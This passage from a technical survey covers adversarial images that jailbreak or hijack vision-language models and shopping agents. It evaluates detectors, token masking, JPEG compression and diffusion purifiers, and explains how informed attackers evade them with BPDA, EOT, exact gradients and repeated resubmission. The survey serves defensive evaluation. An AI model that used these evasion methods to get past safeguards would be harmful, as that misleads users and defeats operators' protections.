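3. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct S from safe inputs only.
4. Flag a new input if the squared error ‖Ŝ − S‖² exceeds a threshold, where Ŝ is the reconstruction.

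LoD and HiddenDetect are based on the idea that a jailbreak changes the model's output without erasing the signs of a harmful request from the earlier layers. Liang and colleagues tested five jailbreaks, two of which use perturbed images, on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. At a 1% false positive rate, LoD caught an average of at least 99.9% of attacks on each model. HiddenDetect caught about half on LLaVA and CogVLM but only 8.7% on Qwen. LoD took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input and HiddenDetect took 0.39 to 0.86 seconds.

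LoD's near-perfect result depends heavily on which safe inputs it has to accept. Liang and colleagues proposed practical thresholds, set using about 200 ordinary images. On MM-Vet2, a harder set of ordinary questions, the average error exceeded the threshold for all three models (0.107 against 0.075 on LLaVA). The largest errors they report imply that LoD flagged at least 5% to 8% of these harmless inputs, and probably many more. All of the attacked inputs contained harmful requests, so the test doesn't show whether LoD would detect a hijack.

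The table brings together the best available figures for each detector. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Detector | What it needs | Attacks tested | Detection | False positive rate | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, adapted to VLMs | Two outputs from the main model | False captions and answers | 51% to 65% accuracy | Not reported | Not reported |
| CIDER | Image and question | Jailbreaks | 80% to 94% | 5% by design, probably higher | About 1 s |
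| MirrorCheck, five encoders | Main model's output | False captions and answers | 78% to 91% | 9% to 22% | 1.2 to 15 s |
| DE-FIVE | Pixels and the vision encoder's activations | Hijacks and jailbreaks | AUROC 0.95 | Not reported | Not reported |
| JailDAM | Image and question | Jailbreaks with visible harmful content | AUROC 0.955 | Not reported | Fastest in its comparison |
| HiddenDetect | Main model's activations | Jailbreaks | 9% to 50% | 1% | 0.4 to 0.9 s |
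| LoD | Main model's activations | Jailbreaks | Over 99% | 1%, higher on harder questions | 0.3 to 0.6 s |

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector with excellent test results can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one image in 100,000 is perturbed, and a detector catches 95% of perturbed images with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 10 million images, 100 are perturbed and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless images, which is about 1,050 for each attack caught. In general,

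false alarms per attack caught = FPR · (1 − p) / (TPR · p),

where p is the share of images that are perturbed, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The ratio is roughly inversely proportional to p. On a marketplace where one photo in 1,000 is hostile, the same detector would raise only about 10 false alarms per catch.

A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks when the scores of clean and perturbed images are farther apart. The next table compares two detectors, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The strong detector is the one in the example, with an AUROC of 0.997. The weaker one has an AUROC of 0.95, about the same as DE-FIVE's. Each row covers 10 million images, of which 100 are perturbed.

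| False positive rate | Harmless images flagged | Caught by strong detector | False alarms per catch | Caught by weaker detector | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 99 | 5,050 | 75 | 6,600 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | 1,050 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 81 | 120 | 22 | 450 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 60 | 17 | 8 | 120 |

If a detector's scores for clean and perturbed images are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.95 means that it misses half of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and nearly all of them at 0.01%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so someone choosing a detector should ask for its true positive rate at a false positive rate they can accept.

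Published tests are too small to show whether a detector's false positive rate is below 0.01%. Showing that with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 clean images without a single false alarm. Liang and colleagues used 400 safe inputs in their main test, so their 1% false positive rate corresponds to four images. An operator can measure the rate fairly easily by running a detector on ordinary traffic without acting on its alarms, since nearly all of those images will be harmless.

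### What to do after an alarm

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Refusing to answer does the most harm, as CIDER's 30% loss on MM-Vet suggests. In a chat, the user can try another picture. On a shopping page, an agent that stopped at every alarm would let any seller block it by uploading one suspicious photo. It would be better to hide the flagged photo from the model and keep the product's name, price and description.

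The assistant could also ask users whether they took the picture themselves or found it on an unfamiliar website, and ask them to confirm a purchase or an email before it acts. Asking whether the picture looks normal would achieve little, because people can't reliably see a perturbation. The CIDER, MirrorCheck, DE-FIVE and JailDAM papers did not test asking the user. At 1,000 false alarms per attack, users would probably learn to approve everything, so it makes sense to ask only when the assistant is about to do something hard to undo.

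For harmful requests, a warning to the model may be enough. When JailDAM's defensive version flags an input, it adds a prompt instructing the VLM to refuse. With this defense, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 97% to 98% of jailbreaks, compared with 28% to 52% without a defense. About 98% of its refusals were justified, but jailbreaks were far more common in these tests than they would be in real traffic. A warning is less promising against a hijack, because the model should still carry out the user's request and the warning doesn't identify which part of the model's perception is unreliable.

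If a system purifies flagged images instead of rejecting them, a false alarm removes a little detail but the user still gets an answer. In the shopping-page test by Lin and colleagues, running the four-step purifier on every page lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. If a detector sent it only 1% of harmless pages, the average loss would be about 0.03 points. But attacks that the detector misses would reach the model unpurified. The web-hardened photos misled the agent on 62% of pages without purification and 15% with it. With a detector that catches half of the photos, the agent would choose wrongly on about 38%. An operator who can accept the 3-point loss is better off purifying every image.

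The purifier also has to be strong enough to remove the attack. When CIDER flagged an image, Xu and colleagues tried giving the model the denoised version instead of refusing the request. This hardly affected scores on ordinary questions, but it lost most of the protection because many of the denoised images still worked as jailbreaks.

### Masking the tokens that carry the attack

An operator with the model's weights can remove just the suspicious part of an image. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for that part by sliding a mask along the visual tokens of a hijacking image. The image, made with Bailey and colleagues' method, forced Qwen2-VL to print a fixed sentence. The mask made little difference at most positions, but at a few narrow stretches it sharply reduced the attack's success rate. The attack depended on a small share of the tokens, even though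 the perturbation covered the whole picture.

Their defense, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), finds these tokens without knowing the attacker's aim:

1. Encode the image into visual tokens e₁ to eₙ.
2. Run the model up to its first output token, and take the vector h₁ from the last hidden layer.
3. Calculate how strongly each visual token affects the length of that vector.
4. Replace the 5% of visual tokens with the strongest effect with zeros.
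5. Generate the answer from the remaining tokens.

The score in step 3 is

sⱼ = ‖ ∇ ‖h₁‖₂ ‖₂,

where the gradient is taken with respect to token eⱼ. A simpler score would use the probability of the first output word. That fails when the attacker's text starts with the same word as the normal answer, such as "I", because the probability of that word then reveals little about the attack. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that their score ranks tokens almost as the attacker's own loss would. The proof assumes, however, that the direction in h₁ that produces the rest of the attacker's text is roughly parallel to h₁ itself, and nothing guarantees this in practice. When the first words did match, GTM left a success rate of 24.6%, compared with 30.9% for the simpler score and 0.9% for both when the words differed.

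GTM performed well against attackers who did not account for it. The first three rows of the table average results across five kinds of hijack, including false answers, privacy leaks and useless output.

| Attack | Model | No defense | GTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of hijack | Qwen2-VL | 90.5% | 0% |
| Five kinds of hijack | Phi-3 Vision | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| Five kinds of hijack | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.6% | 1.3% |
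| Fixed sentence, 16/255 | Qwen2-VL | 100% | 2.7% |
| Fixed sentence, 64/255 | Qwen2-VL | 100% | 5.5% |
| Leaked text, 16/255 | Qwen2-VL | 67.3% | 0% |
| Jailbreak, 16/255 | Qwen2-VL | 78.2% | 0% |

DiffPure stopped all the hijacks, including the fixed sentence and the leak, but took 7.22 seconds per input, compared with 3.50 for GTM and 3.28 with no defense. GTM was less reliable against a visible patch that could appear anywhere in the picture, lowering the attack's success rate from 48.2% to 13.6%.

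GTM has no detector, so it removes 5% of the tokens from every image, harmless or not. In additional tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.3 to 56.8 on MM-Vet, and its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8% on a benchmark about tiny objects in very large photographs. These results contradict their description of the effect on ordinary tasks as virtually nil. The tokens that most influence an answer about a clean image are often the ones that contain the answer. If a detector triggered GTM for only 1% of harmless images, the average loss on MM-Vet would fall from 5.5 points to roughly 0.06, but GTM would then stop only the attacks that the detector flagged.

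## Testing simple transformations and detectors against informed attackers

Most of the scores above for simple transformations and detectors come from tests in which the attacker ignored the defense. A proper test has to include an adaptive attack and make sure that the attack works. That can be difficult, because an attack may fail with the same score whether the defense is strong or the tester's gradients were useless.

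### Why a broken attack looks like a strong defense

PGD moves each pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss. It stalls if the defense hides that direction, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

JPEG compression masks gradients by rounding. In the earlier example, the encoder stored a coefficient of 34 as 2, and it would also store 34.1 or 39 as 2. Since a small change to the coefficient has no effect on the output, the derivative is zero, and the same is true of nearly every coefficient in the image. A tester who runs PGD through ordinary JPEG code therefore gets a gradient of zeros, so the image never changes and the attack appears to fail. Yet raising the coefficient by 7 would have changed the stored number to 3, so an attack may well have been possible.

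If a defense adds fresh random noise to each image, the gradient an attacker computes depends partly on the noise drawn. An image optimized for one draw may fail on the draw that the model receives.

Researchers learned to look for these problems by breaking defenses for image classifiers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detectors, often by adding the detector to the attacker's loss. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. These included the transformations of Guo and colleagues and the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, both of which fell to 0% robust accuracy. Many developers then began running their own adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had tried to test them this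 way.

### Approximating a step that has no useful gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's remedy for steps such as rounding is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the defense and L(y) the attacker's loss when the model reads image y. The tester needs the gradient of L(g(x)) with respect to the incoming image x. BPDA estimates it as

∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ Jₕ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵧ L(y), evaluated at y = g(x),

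where h is a smooth function that behaves roughly like g, and Jₕ is the table of its derivatives, which gives the effect of each input pixel on each output pixel. The tester runs the real defense forward, so the loss is exact. The approximation enters only when the tester works backward from the loss to the pixels.

A usable transformation barely changes the picture, so g(x) is close to x. The simplest choice is therefore h(x) = x, which treats the gradient at the transformed image as the gradient at the original. A closer approximation for JPEG replaces only the rounding. Lin and colleagues' version rounds normally in the forward direction and ignores the rounding in the backward direction, so the derivative in the example above becomes 1 instead of 0. That is right on average, because rounding doesn't change the average movement of the coefficients.

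### Averaging over random choices

The remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles. The tester looks for an image that works on average over the defense's random choices r:

minimize E[ L(gᵣ(x′)) ], with gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(gᵣᵢ(x′)),

where the sum runs over n random draws. The parts of the gradient that are specific to single draws largely cancel, and what remains of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the specific part is five times as large as the shared part in one draw, it is half as large after averaging 100 draws. Those draws needn't all fall in the same step of PGD, because errors also cancel from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues used only two draws of noise per step over 60 steps. They then scored the finished images on fresh draws,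 since an image might otherwise succeed only on the noise used to compute it.

A few checks can reveal that an attack is broken:

- A larger perturbation budget should never make the attack less successful, and a very large one should defeat almost any defense, because the attacker can then replace the picture.
- Running the attack for more steps should make little difference.
- An adaptive attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the defense, because an adaptive attacker can always choose to ignore it.

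Even an attack that passes these checks gives only an upper limit on a defense's robustness, because someone else might find a stronger attack.

### PRAC and JPEG compression

Seip and Hein tested JPEG compression as a defense for shopping agents, with and without an adaptive attacker. Their PRAC attack draws the model's attention to one of five product photos, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker can't know where the photo will appear, so PRAC averages over all five positions and over changing sets of competing products. On Qwen3-VL, the photo's share of the attention on the page rose from 7.3% to 20.4%.

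The researchers optimized 40 photos for each model and showed each one on 25 pages, alongside competing products not used in the optimization. An attack succeeded if the agent named or clicked the product in the altered photo. Because there were five products, even unaltered photos had a success rate of about 20%.

When the attackers ignored compression, JPEG at quality 75 cut PRAC's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, about the chance rate. Seip and Hein then added a differentiable approximation of JPEG to the optimization and tested the new photos with real JPEG compression, and the success rate rose to 53.3%.

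| Model | Unaltered photo | PRAC, no defense | PRAC, JPEG | PRAC optimized through JPEG, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

The last column shows that JPEG still helped against attackers who knew about it, but it is further from solving the problem than the third column alone would suggest. These attackers regained 44% of the success they had lost to compression on Qwen3-VL, 37% on EvoCUA and less than a fifth each on GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL. Seip and Hein say that the adaptive attack recovers a large part of the loss, which overstates the recovery on the last two models. A better-optimized attack might do more damage on all four.

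Other transformations looked just as effective against attacks that ignored them. On Qwen3-VL, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 lowered PRAC's success rate to 20.6%, and the stronger of two blurs lowered it to 25.1%. Seip and Hein did not test either against adaptive attacks. They note that all the transformations they tried except noise are deterministic, so an attacker can include them in the optimization. But EOT lets an attacker include noise too.

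The choice of attack also matters a great deal when the attacker doesn't know the defense. WebMirage, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, still succeeded in 75.2% of cases after JPEG compression at the same quality. Lin and colleagues applied Seip and Hein's JPEG and blur settings to their own shopping pages. The agent chose correctly on 95.0% to 96.7% of pages with PRAC photos but only 28.3% to 31.7% of pages with the web-hardened photos, which had a budget eight times as large.

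### Adaptive attacks with a larger budget

Lin and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, optimizing photos through each defense with a perturbation budget of 64/255. They used BPDA for JPEG and EOT for noise. The table gives robust accuracy on 60 pages, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Defense | Attackers who did not know the defense | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
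| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |

Picking one of the five products at random would be right 20% of the time, so the agent did worse than guessing with either defense. The difference between 8.3% and 12.1% is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the noise's randomness helped.

JPEG did much worse here than in the PRAC results, probably largely because of the larger budget. A change of 64 brightness steps can push many coefficients past a rounding boundary, while a change of 8 often can't. Lin and colleagues also optimized each photo for the same page they scored it on, which a real seller couldn't do. That advantage may be small, since WebMirage lost little when the page differed from the simulated ones.

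*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) provides further evidence from an older model, MiniGPT-4. With its images, the model still answers the user's question, but in a way the attacker has chosen. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, one kind of image made MiniGPT-4 answer in Spanish 80% of the time, and another made it add an advertisement 51% of the time. Neither happened with unaltered images. Lin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that adaptive attacks get past input transformations on MiniGPT-4 as well as on classifiers.

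### Preparing for a range of settings

An attacker who doesn't know the exact JPEG quality can optimize an image to survive a range of qualities. Lin and colleagues tested this on questions about text in photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their first set of attacks included images optimized to survive random JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. They then added images optimized for qualities from 10 to 95, and scored each defense against whichever image harmed it most. The table gives robust accuracy.

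| JPEG quality used as the defense | First set of attacks | With attacks prepared for low qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.9% | 57.1% |
| 30 | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| 50 | 47.9% | 47.1% |

With the first set, compressing to quality 20 looked 19 points better than compressing to quality 50. The added attacks cut that lead to 10 points, so about half the apparent advantage of stronger compression came from a setting the attackers hadn't prepared for. Compression still helped, since the undefended model answered only 22.8% of the questions correctly against the full set. An attacker who knew the quality was exactly 20 could probably lower the 57.1% accuracy further.

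Lin and colleagues also checked how much of JPEG's effect comes from rounding the perturbation away. For each image, they used the rounding condition to predict the share of coefficients that would return to their clean values. The predicted share correlated only weakly with robust accuracy (0.19 on the photographs and 0.26 on shopping pages), so it is a poor substitute for attacking the defended model.

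### Detectors

To get past a detector, an attacker needs one image that both achieves the original aim and looks normal to the detector. A tester can express this as

minimize L_task + λ · L_det,

where L_task is the usual loss, L_det falls as the detector's suspicion falls, and λ sets the balance between them. The tester should count a success only when the same image does both, at the threshold that the operator would use. Otherwise, an image might count as an evasion merely because it has lost its effect on the model and become harmless.

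Fares and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on MirrorCheck, which redraws an image from the VLM's caption and compares the two pictures. They tested a randomized version that chooses its image generator and encoders at random for each input. It also adds a little fresh noise to the encoders' weights each time. For this test,

L_det = E[ 1 − (1/N) · Σ Sⱼ ],

where Sⱼ is the similarity between the attacked image and the redrawn one according to encoder j, and N is the number of encoders that the detector can choose from.

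Gradients can't pass through the caption because it consists of discrete words. Fares and colleagues got around this with BPDA, using the real caption in the forward pass and an adapter in the backward pass. The adapter is a small network that translates the captioning model's internal features into the generator's input, and they trained it on 34,000 pairs of features from clean images. They handled the detector's random choices with EOT, optimizing against all ten available encoders at once.

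MirrorCheck appeared to hold up very well in a test of only ten pairs of images and attack targets. When the noise in the weights was low or moderate, its detection accuracy was more than 98% with seven or more encoders and nearly 95% with three. The worst result was 71%, with one encoder and the strongest noise. With so few pairs, the detector's true miss rate could be about 25% even if it had caught all ten attacks.

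The results also fail one of the checks above. With seven encoders, the randomized detector was about 91% accurate on images from a standard transfer attack on the same VLM. That attack was not designed to evade the detector, yet the adaptive attack, which was, was caught more often. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the 91% counts false alarms on clean images as errors and the adaptive figure may not. Still, the adaptive attack was most likely poorly optimized, perhaps because the adapter gave misleading gradients. The test is therefore weak evidence that MirrorCheck resists evasion.

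Some attackers wouldn't need to evade MirrorCheck, because it flags an image only when the model describes it wrongly. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, the attacker controlled the language, tone or political slant of MiniGPT-4's answers, yet a judge model found about 97% of them relevant to the altered picture. MirrorCheck's image generator, given such an answer, should draw something close to the original.

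Xu and colleagues tested CIDER, and Zhong and colleagues tested DE-FIVE, on images from existing attacks. Neither paper reports a test against an attacker who tries to evade the detector. The figures given earlier for JailDAM, HiddenDetect and LoD also come from standard jailbreaks, so they don't show how well those detectors would withstand evasion.

CIDER and DE-FIVE seem likely to do worse in such a test. CIDER uses LLaVA's public encoders, so an attacker can compute its similarity scores. Its denoiser is random and takes many steps, so computing the gradient would take a lot of computation, but it would still be possible. DE-FIVE's frequency score is a simple formula applied to the pixels, and attackers can largely choose which frequencies to change. Lin and colleagues, for example, fooled an agent with smooth changes alone. DE-FIVE's other score relies on reference images, which an operator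 could keep private, but an attacker could probably approximate them with images from published attacks.

Informed attackers have also evaded defenses for classifiers, as He and colleagues did with feature squeezing in 2017. Until someone outside the development team has seriously tried to evade a VLM detector, its published detection rate applies only to attackers who are unaware of the detector.

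### Whether secrecy and randomness help

An operator could reply that real attackers aren't told which defense is in use. Attackers who have to guess the transformation, or who face random settings, must spend more effort and will fail more often. The PRAC results support this. With JPEG in place, the attack succeeded 22.6% of the time on average across the four models when the attackers ignored compression, and 41.3% when they optimized for it. Keeping the use of JPEG secret from these attackers would therefore have cut their success rate almost in half.

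That benefit depends on the attacker not anticipating JPEG, which is one of the first defenses anyone would try. Lin and colleagues' web-hardened photos still misled the agent on most pages after JPEG compression at quality 60, even though the attackers didn't know the defense. An attacker who prepares for several transformations at once can treat a secret setting as one more random choice to average over. Changing the setting daily would achieve little if the attacker had already prepared for the whole range.

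The extra computation is also manageable. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* reports that optimizing one image against MiniGPT-4 took about 3.5 hours on a single graphics card. Averaging over eight random draws at every step would raise that to 28 hours at most. The attacker runs the optimization once per image, and a product photo can then work on every agent that visits the page.

Attackers can also test their images in advance and keep the best, as Seip and Hein point out. Suppose each new image has a 10% chance of getting past a secret but fixed defense. After 20 independent attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one image has worked, and that image will keep working until the operator changes the system. A random defense stays useful for longer, because an image that gets past it on 10% of draws will still fail on 90% of later attempts. But attackers can use EOT to find images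 that work on most draws, as Lin and colleagues' result for random noise shows.

Keeping the model's weights secret seems to protect more than keeping the transformation secret, at least against attacks that aim for a precise action. Seip and Hein optimized product photos jointly on three open models and tested them on two small commercial ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the product 25.0% of the time with the altered photo and 21.0% with the unaltered one, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 17.9% and 20.9% of the time. Secret weights protect much less against attackers who only want a false description, since M-Attack-V2 can produce one on most commercial models.

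Keeping a defense's settings private has no downside, so an operator may as well do it. The benefit will depend mostly on how many attempts the attacker gets. Zhong and colleagues describe a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé photo for a company's screening tool to read. If the tool is private, the applicant has one attempt and may never learn whether it worked. But a seller on a public marketplace can use the same shopping agent as the customers and test new photos until one succeeds.

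## Testing diffusion purifiers against informed attackers

A seller who can repeatedly test photos on a shopping agent can also test them against a diffusion purifier. Robustness to such attacks is harder to measure for diffusion purifiers than for JPEG compression or added noise, and early tests greatly overestimated it. On image classifiers, better tests have lowered the estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy from about 70% to about 40%, or below 20% if the attacker gets ten attempts with each image.

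### Why purifiers are hard to test

DiffPure runs a deep network at every denoising step, often a hundred times or more. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that the chain amounts to thousands of layers, and that PGD has to compute gradients backward through all of them. Over that many layers, a gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. If every step shrank it by 5%, less than 1% would remain after 100 steps.

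Memory is a more practical obstacle. Standard software stores the intermediate results of every layer until it has calculated the gradient, so memory use grows with each denoising step. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked a purifier this way on a single CIFAR-10 image and ran out of graphics memory beyond 150 steps.

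The purifier also draws fresh noise on every run, so the gradient is noisy and the result of any single run is partly luck.

Many testers avoided the memory problem with shortcuts. One was BPDA, which treats a defense as if it returned its input unchanged. That is nearly true of JPEG, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images. Another was the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the denoising process instead of storing every step. It is exact in theory but in practice depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

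Checkpointing avoids both the approximation and the memory problem:

1. Run the purifier forward, saving only the image and the noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image.
3. Rerun the last denoising step from its saved image, and use it to convert the gradient into one for that step's input.
4. Discard that step's intermediate results and repeat step 3 for the step before it, until the gradient reaches the incoming image.

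In symbols, step 3 is ∇ₓₜ L = Jₜᵀ · ∇ₓₜ₋₁ L, where Jₜ holds the derivatives of one denoising step. Apart from the small saved images, memory use no longer depends on the number of steps. The attack takes about twice as long because it computes every step twice.

### Errors in the gradient

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) showed how much the shortcuts had inflated the results. Lee and Kim attacked CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, running PGD with EOT to average over the purifier's noise. DiffPure kept 74.4% robust accuracy when the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method, but only 46.8% when it computed them through a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The robust accuracy of GDMP, which uses the incoming image to guide the denoising, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under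 the shortened-purifier attack.

The choice of attack mattered too. AutoAttack, a widely used test made up of four attacks, left DiffPure at 63.6%, almost 17 points higher than PGD did. When Du and colleagues used exact gradients and 20 random draws per step, AutoAttack's main component and ordinary PGD gave results within about a point of each other, so AutoAttack isn't inherently weaker.

Kang and colleagues tried to deal with vanishing gradients by adding a second loss to their attack, DiffAttack. At each noise level, the loss pushes the partly denoised image away from the image the purifier had at that level while adding noise, so the attack receives a signal from many points in the chain. They reported that DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy further than earlier attacks did, by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet at 4/255.

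DiffAttack's extra loss proved largely unnecessary. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier implementation of checkpointing that they examined. In one common library, for example, rounding could make the backward pass call the network at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. After they corrected the gradients, the plain attack did as well as DiffAttack against DiffPure on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a transformer classifier, it lowered robust accuracy to 32.8%, versus 42.2% for DiffAttack.

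To isolate the effect of the gradients, Kassis and colleagues first kept the usual scoring, in which each attacked image is purified once. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 48.1%, from the 62.1% another group had reported, even though Kassis and colleagues' attack used only 10 optimization steps instead of up to 100.

MimicDiffusion is the most extreme case. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. The guidance involves a gradient, and standard software doesn't differentiate through a gradient unless the programmer enables it. The original test therefore gave PGD no meaningful information about the image, and MimicDiffusion appeared to have 92.7% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients, and robust accuracy fell to 25.8% even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

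Exact gradients made a similar difference in Du and colleagues' tests of two purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Both had looked strong mainly because testers couldn't compute those gradients. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 86.1% under BPDA but 41.8% under PGD with exact gradients. An older type of purifier, which moves an image toward more probable pictures in 1,500 small steps, dropped from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.1% with exact gradients.

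### Errors in scoring a random defense

An attacked image may fool the model on some runs of the purifier and not on others. If it does so with probability p, its score depends on how the tester counts runs. The next table assumes 11 independent runs, an odd number so that a vote can't tie:

| Chance that one run fails | One run is right | All 11 runs are right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
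| 5% | 95% | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 9% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.4% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | Almost 0% | 25% |

Scoring each image on a single purification gives the right average over a large test set but a noisy result on a small one. Du and colleagues ran the same attack three times on the same 60 images and got robust accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 purifications per image, the range narrowed to 55.0–58.3%. A single purification also doesn't show what would happen if the attacker submitted the same image again.

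Poor scoring can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose an image fools the classifier on only 3% of runs, but the tester checks it at each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first success. The attack then has a 95% chance of counting as successful. Du and colleagues warn against this practice. When they reran DiffAttack and scored the finished images on 50 fresh purifications, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.6%, not the 46.9% that Kang and colleagues reported.

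Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, counted a defense as broken if any of ten purifications failed, because real attackers can resubmit an image. By that measure, they found robust accuracy below 30% for the defenses they tested. They also argue that using EOT to average gradients over all runs can mislead the attacker, because only some runs are vulnerable. Their attack concentrates on those runs instead.

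That refinement seems to matter less than correct gradients. In Kassis and colleagues' corrected version, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by 1.2 points (three images out of 256) more than the plain attack did. Against GDMP, it did worse than the plain attack.

The table collects the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tests used different classifiers and image samples, so differences of a few points mean little.

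| Test | Gradient | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One run | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | Mean of five tests | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | As first reported | 46.9% |
| DiffAttack, rerun by Du and colleagues | DiffAttack | Average of 50 runs | 61.6% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | DiffHammer | Any failure in 10 runs | 22.7% |
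| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One run | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any failure in 10 runs | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 runs | 39.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 runs | 42.8% |

Two groups with separate code have thus found that DiffPure's accuracy is roughly 40% when it combines several purified copies. That is still well above an undefended classifier's accuracy, which this kind of attack normally reduces to about zero.

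The right score depends on the product. A user trying to get past a chat assistant's refusals can upload the same image repeatedly and needs only one success, so the operator should use the strict score. For a seller's photo, the purifier adds new random noise each time an agent visits the page. If the attack succeeds on 20% of runs, it redirects about a fifth of the agents, so the average is more informative.

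### Does the randomness protect anything?

When a purifier's robustness comes from randomness, a critic could dismiss it as another result of bad testing. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced a test in which the attacker also knows the random draws that the purifier will use. Purifiers showed little ability to remove perturbations in this test, which led the researchers to conclude that purifiers work mostly by making it hard to find an effective direction of attack. Liu and colleagues propose training the diffusion model on perturbed images as well, so that it learns to remove perturbations and doesn't rely only on chance.

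Other evidence suggests that purifiers don't simply restore the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that they more often smooth a perturbation or redirect its effect than reverse it. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that part of the gain in robustness increases with how strongly the purifier compresses the space of inputs (maps different images to more similar ones), so that part would not depend on chance.

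The randomness still provides real protection, because an attacker can't know what noise the purifier will draw and so needs an image that works on most draws. Broken gradients offer no such protection, since an attacker can repair them with better code. An operator who set a constant random seed to make answers reproducible would lose much of the protection, because the draws would become predictable.

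Voting over several purified copies turns this into a more stable defense. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, DiffPure scored 39.5% with a vote over ten copies, compared with 17.2% when any failure among the ten counted. Most of that gain is protection against attackers who resubmit the same image until a run fails. The vote scored lower than the 48.1% they measured for a single run, although that test used a shorter attack. Du and colleagues also found that voting did not improve robustness under a single attack. Combining 50 copies instead of using one raised accuracy on clean images from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.7% to 42.8%. As with SmoothVLM's masked copies, voting helps only with images that fail on fewer than half of the runs, and it hurts the rest.

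Voting also fails against broad, smooth changes. Kassis and colleagues adapted a watermark-removal method that passes the image through a series of filters. Each pixel has its own filter, and the attacker optimizes the filter weights along with a direct change to the pixels, so neighboring pixels change together. The attack limits the visible difference to 0.05 on LPIPS, a level that earlier work had found hard to notice, rather than setting a pixel budget. With voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 copies, and to zero on ImageNet with eight.

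This fits the earlier calculation that noise hides smooth perturbations poorly. *TARO* (2026) tested the same attack on another version of DiffPure and on a purifier with a single denoising step, and measured 0.0% robust accuracy for both. It reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust, but outside researchers would need to attack that purifier before anyone could rely on the result.

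Kassis and colleagues argue that such attacks succeed because the purifier is itself a neural network with exploitable flaws. An attacker with accurate gradients can steer the diffusion model's noise estimates until it produces an image that misleads the classifier. Training the diffusion model on natural images doesn't guarantee that it will produce a natural image from an input designed to mislead it.

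### PureProof and purified images in VLMs

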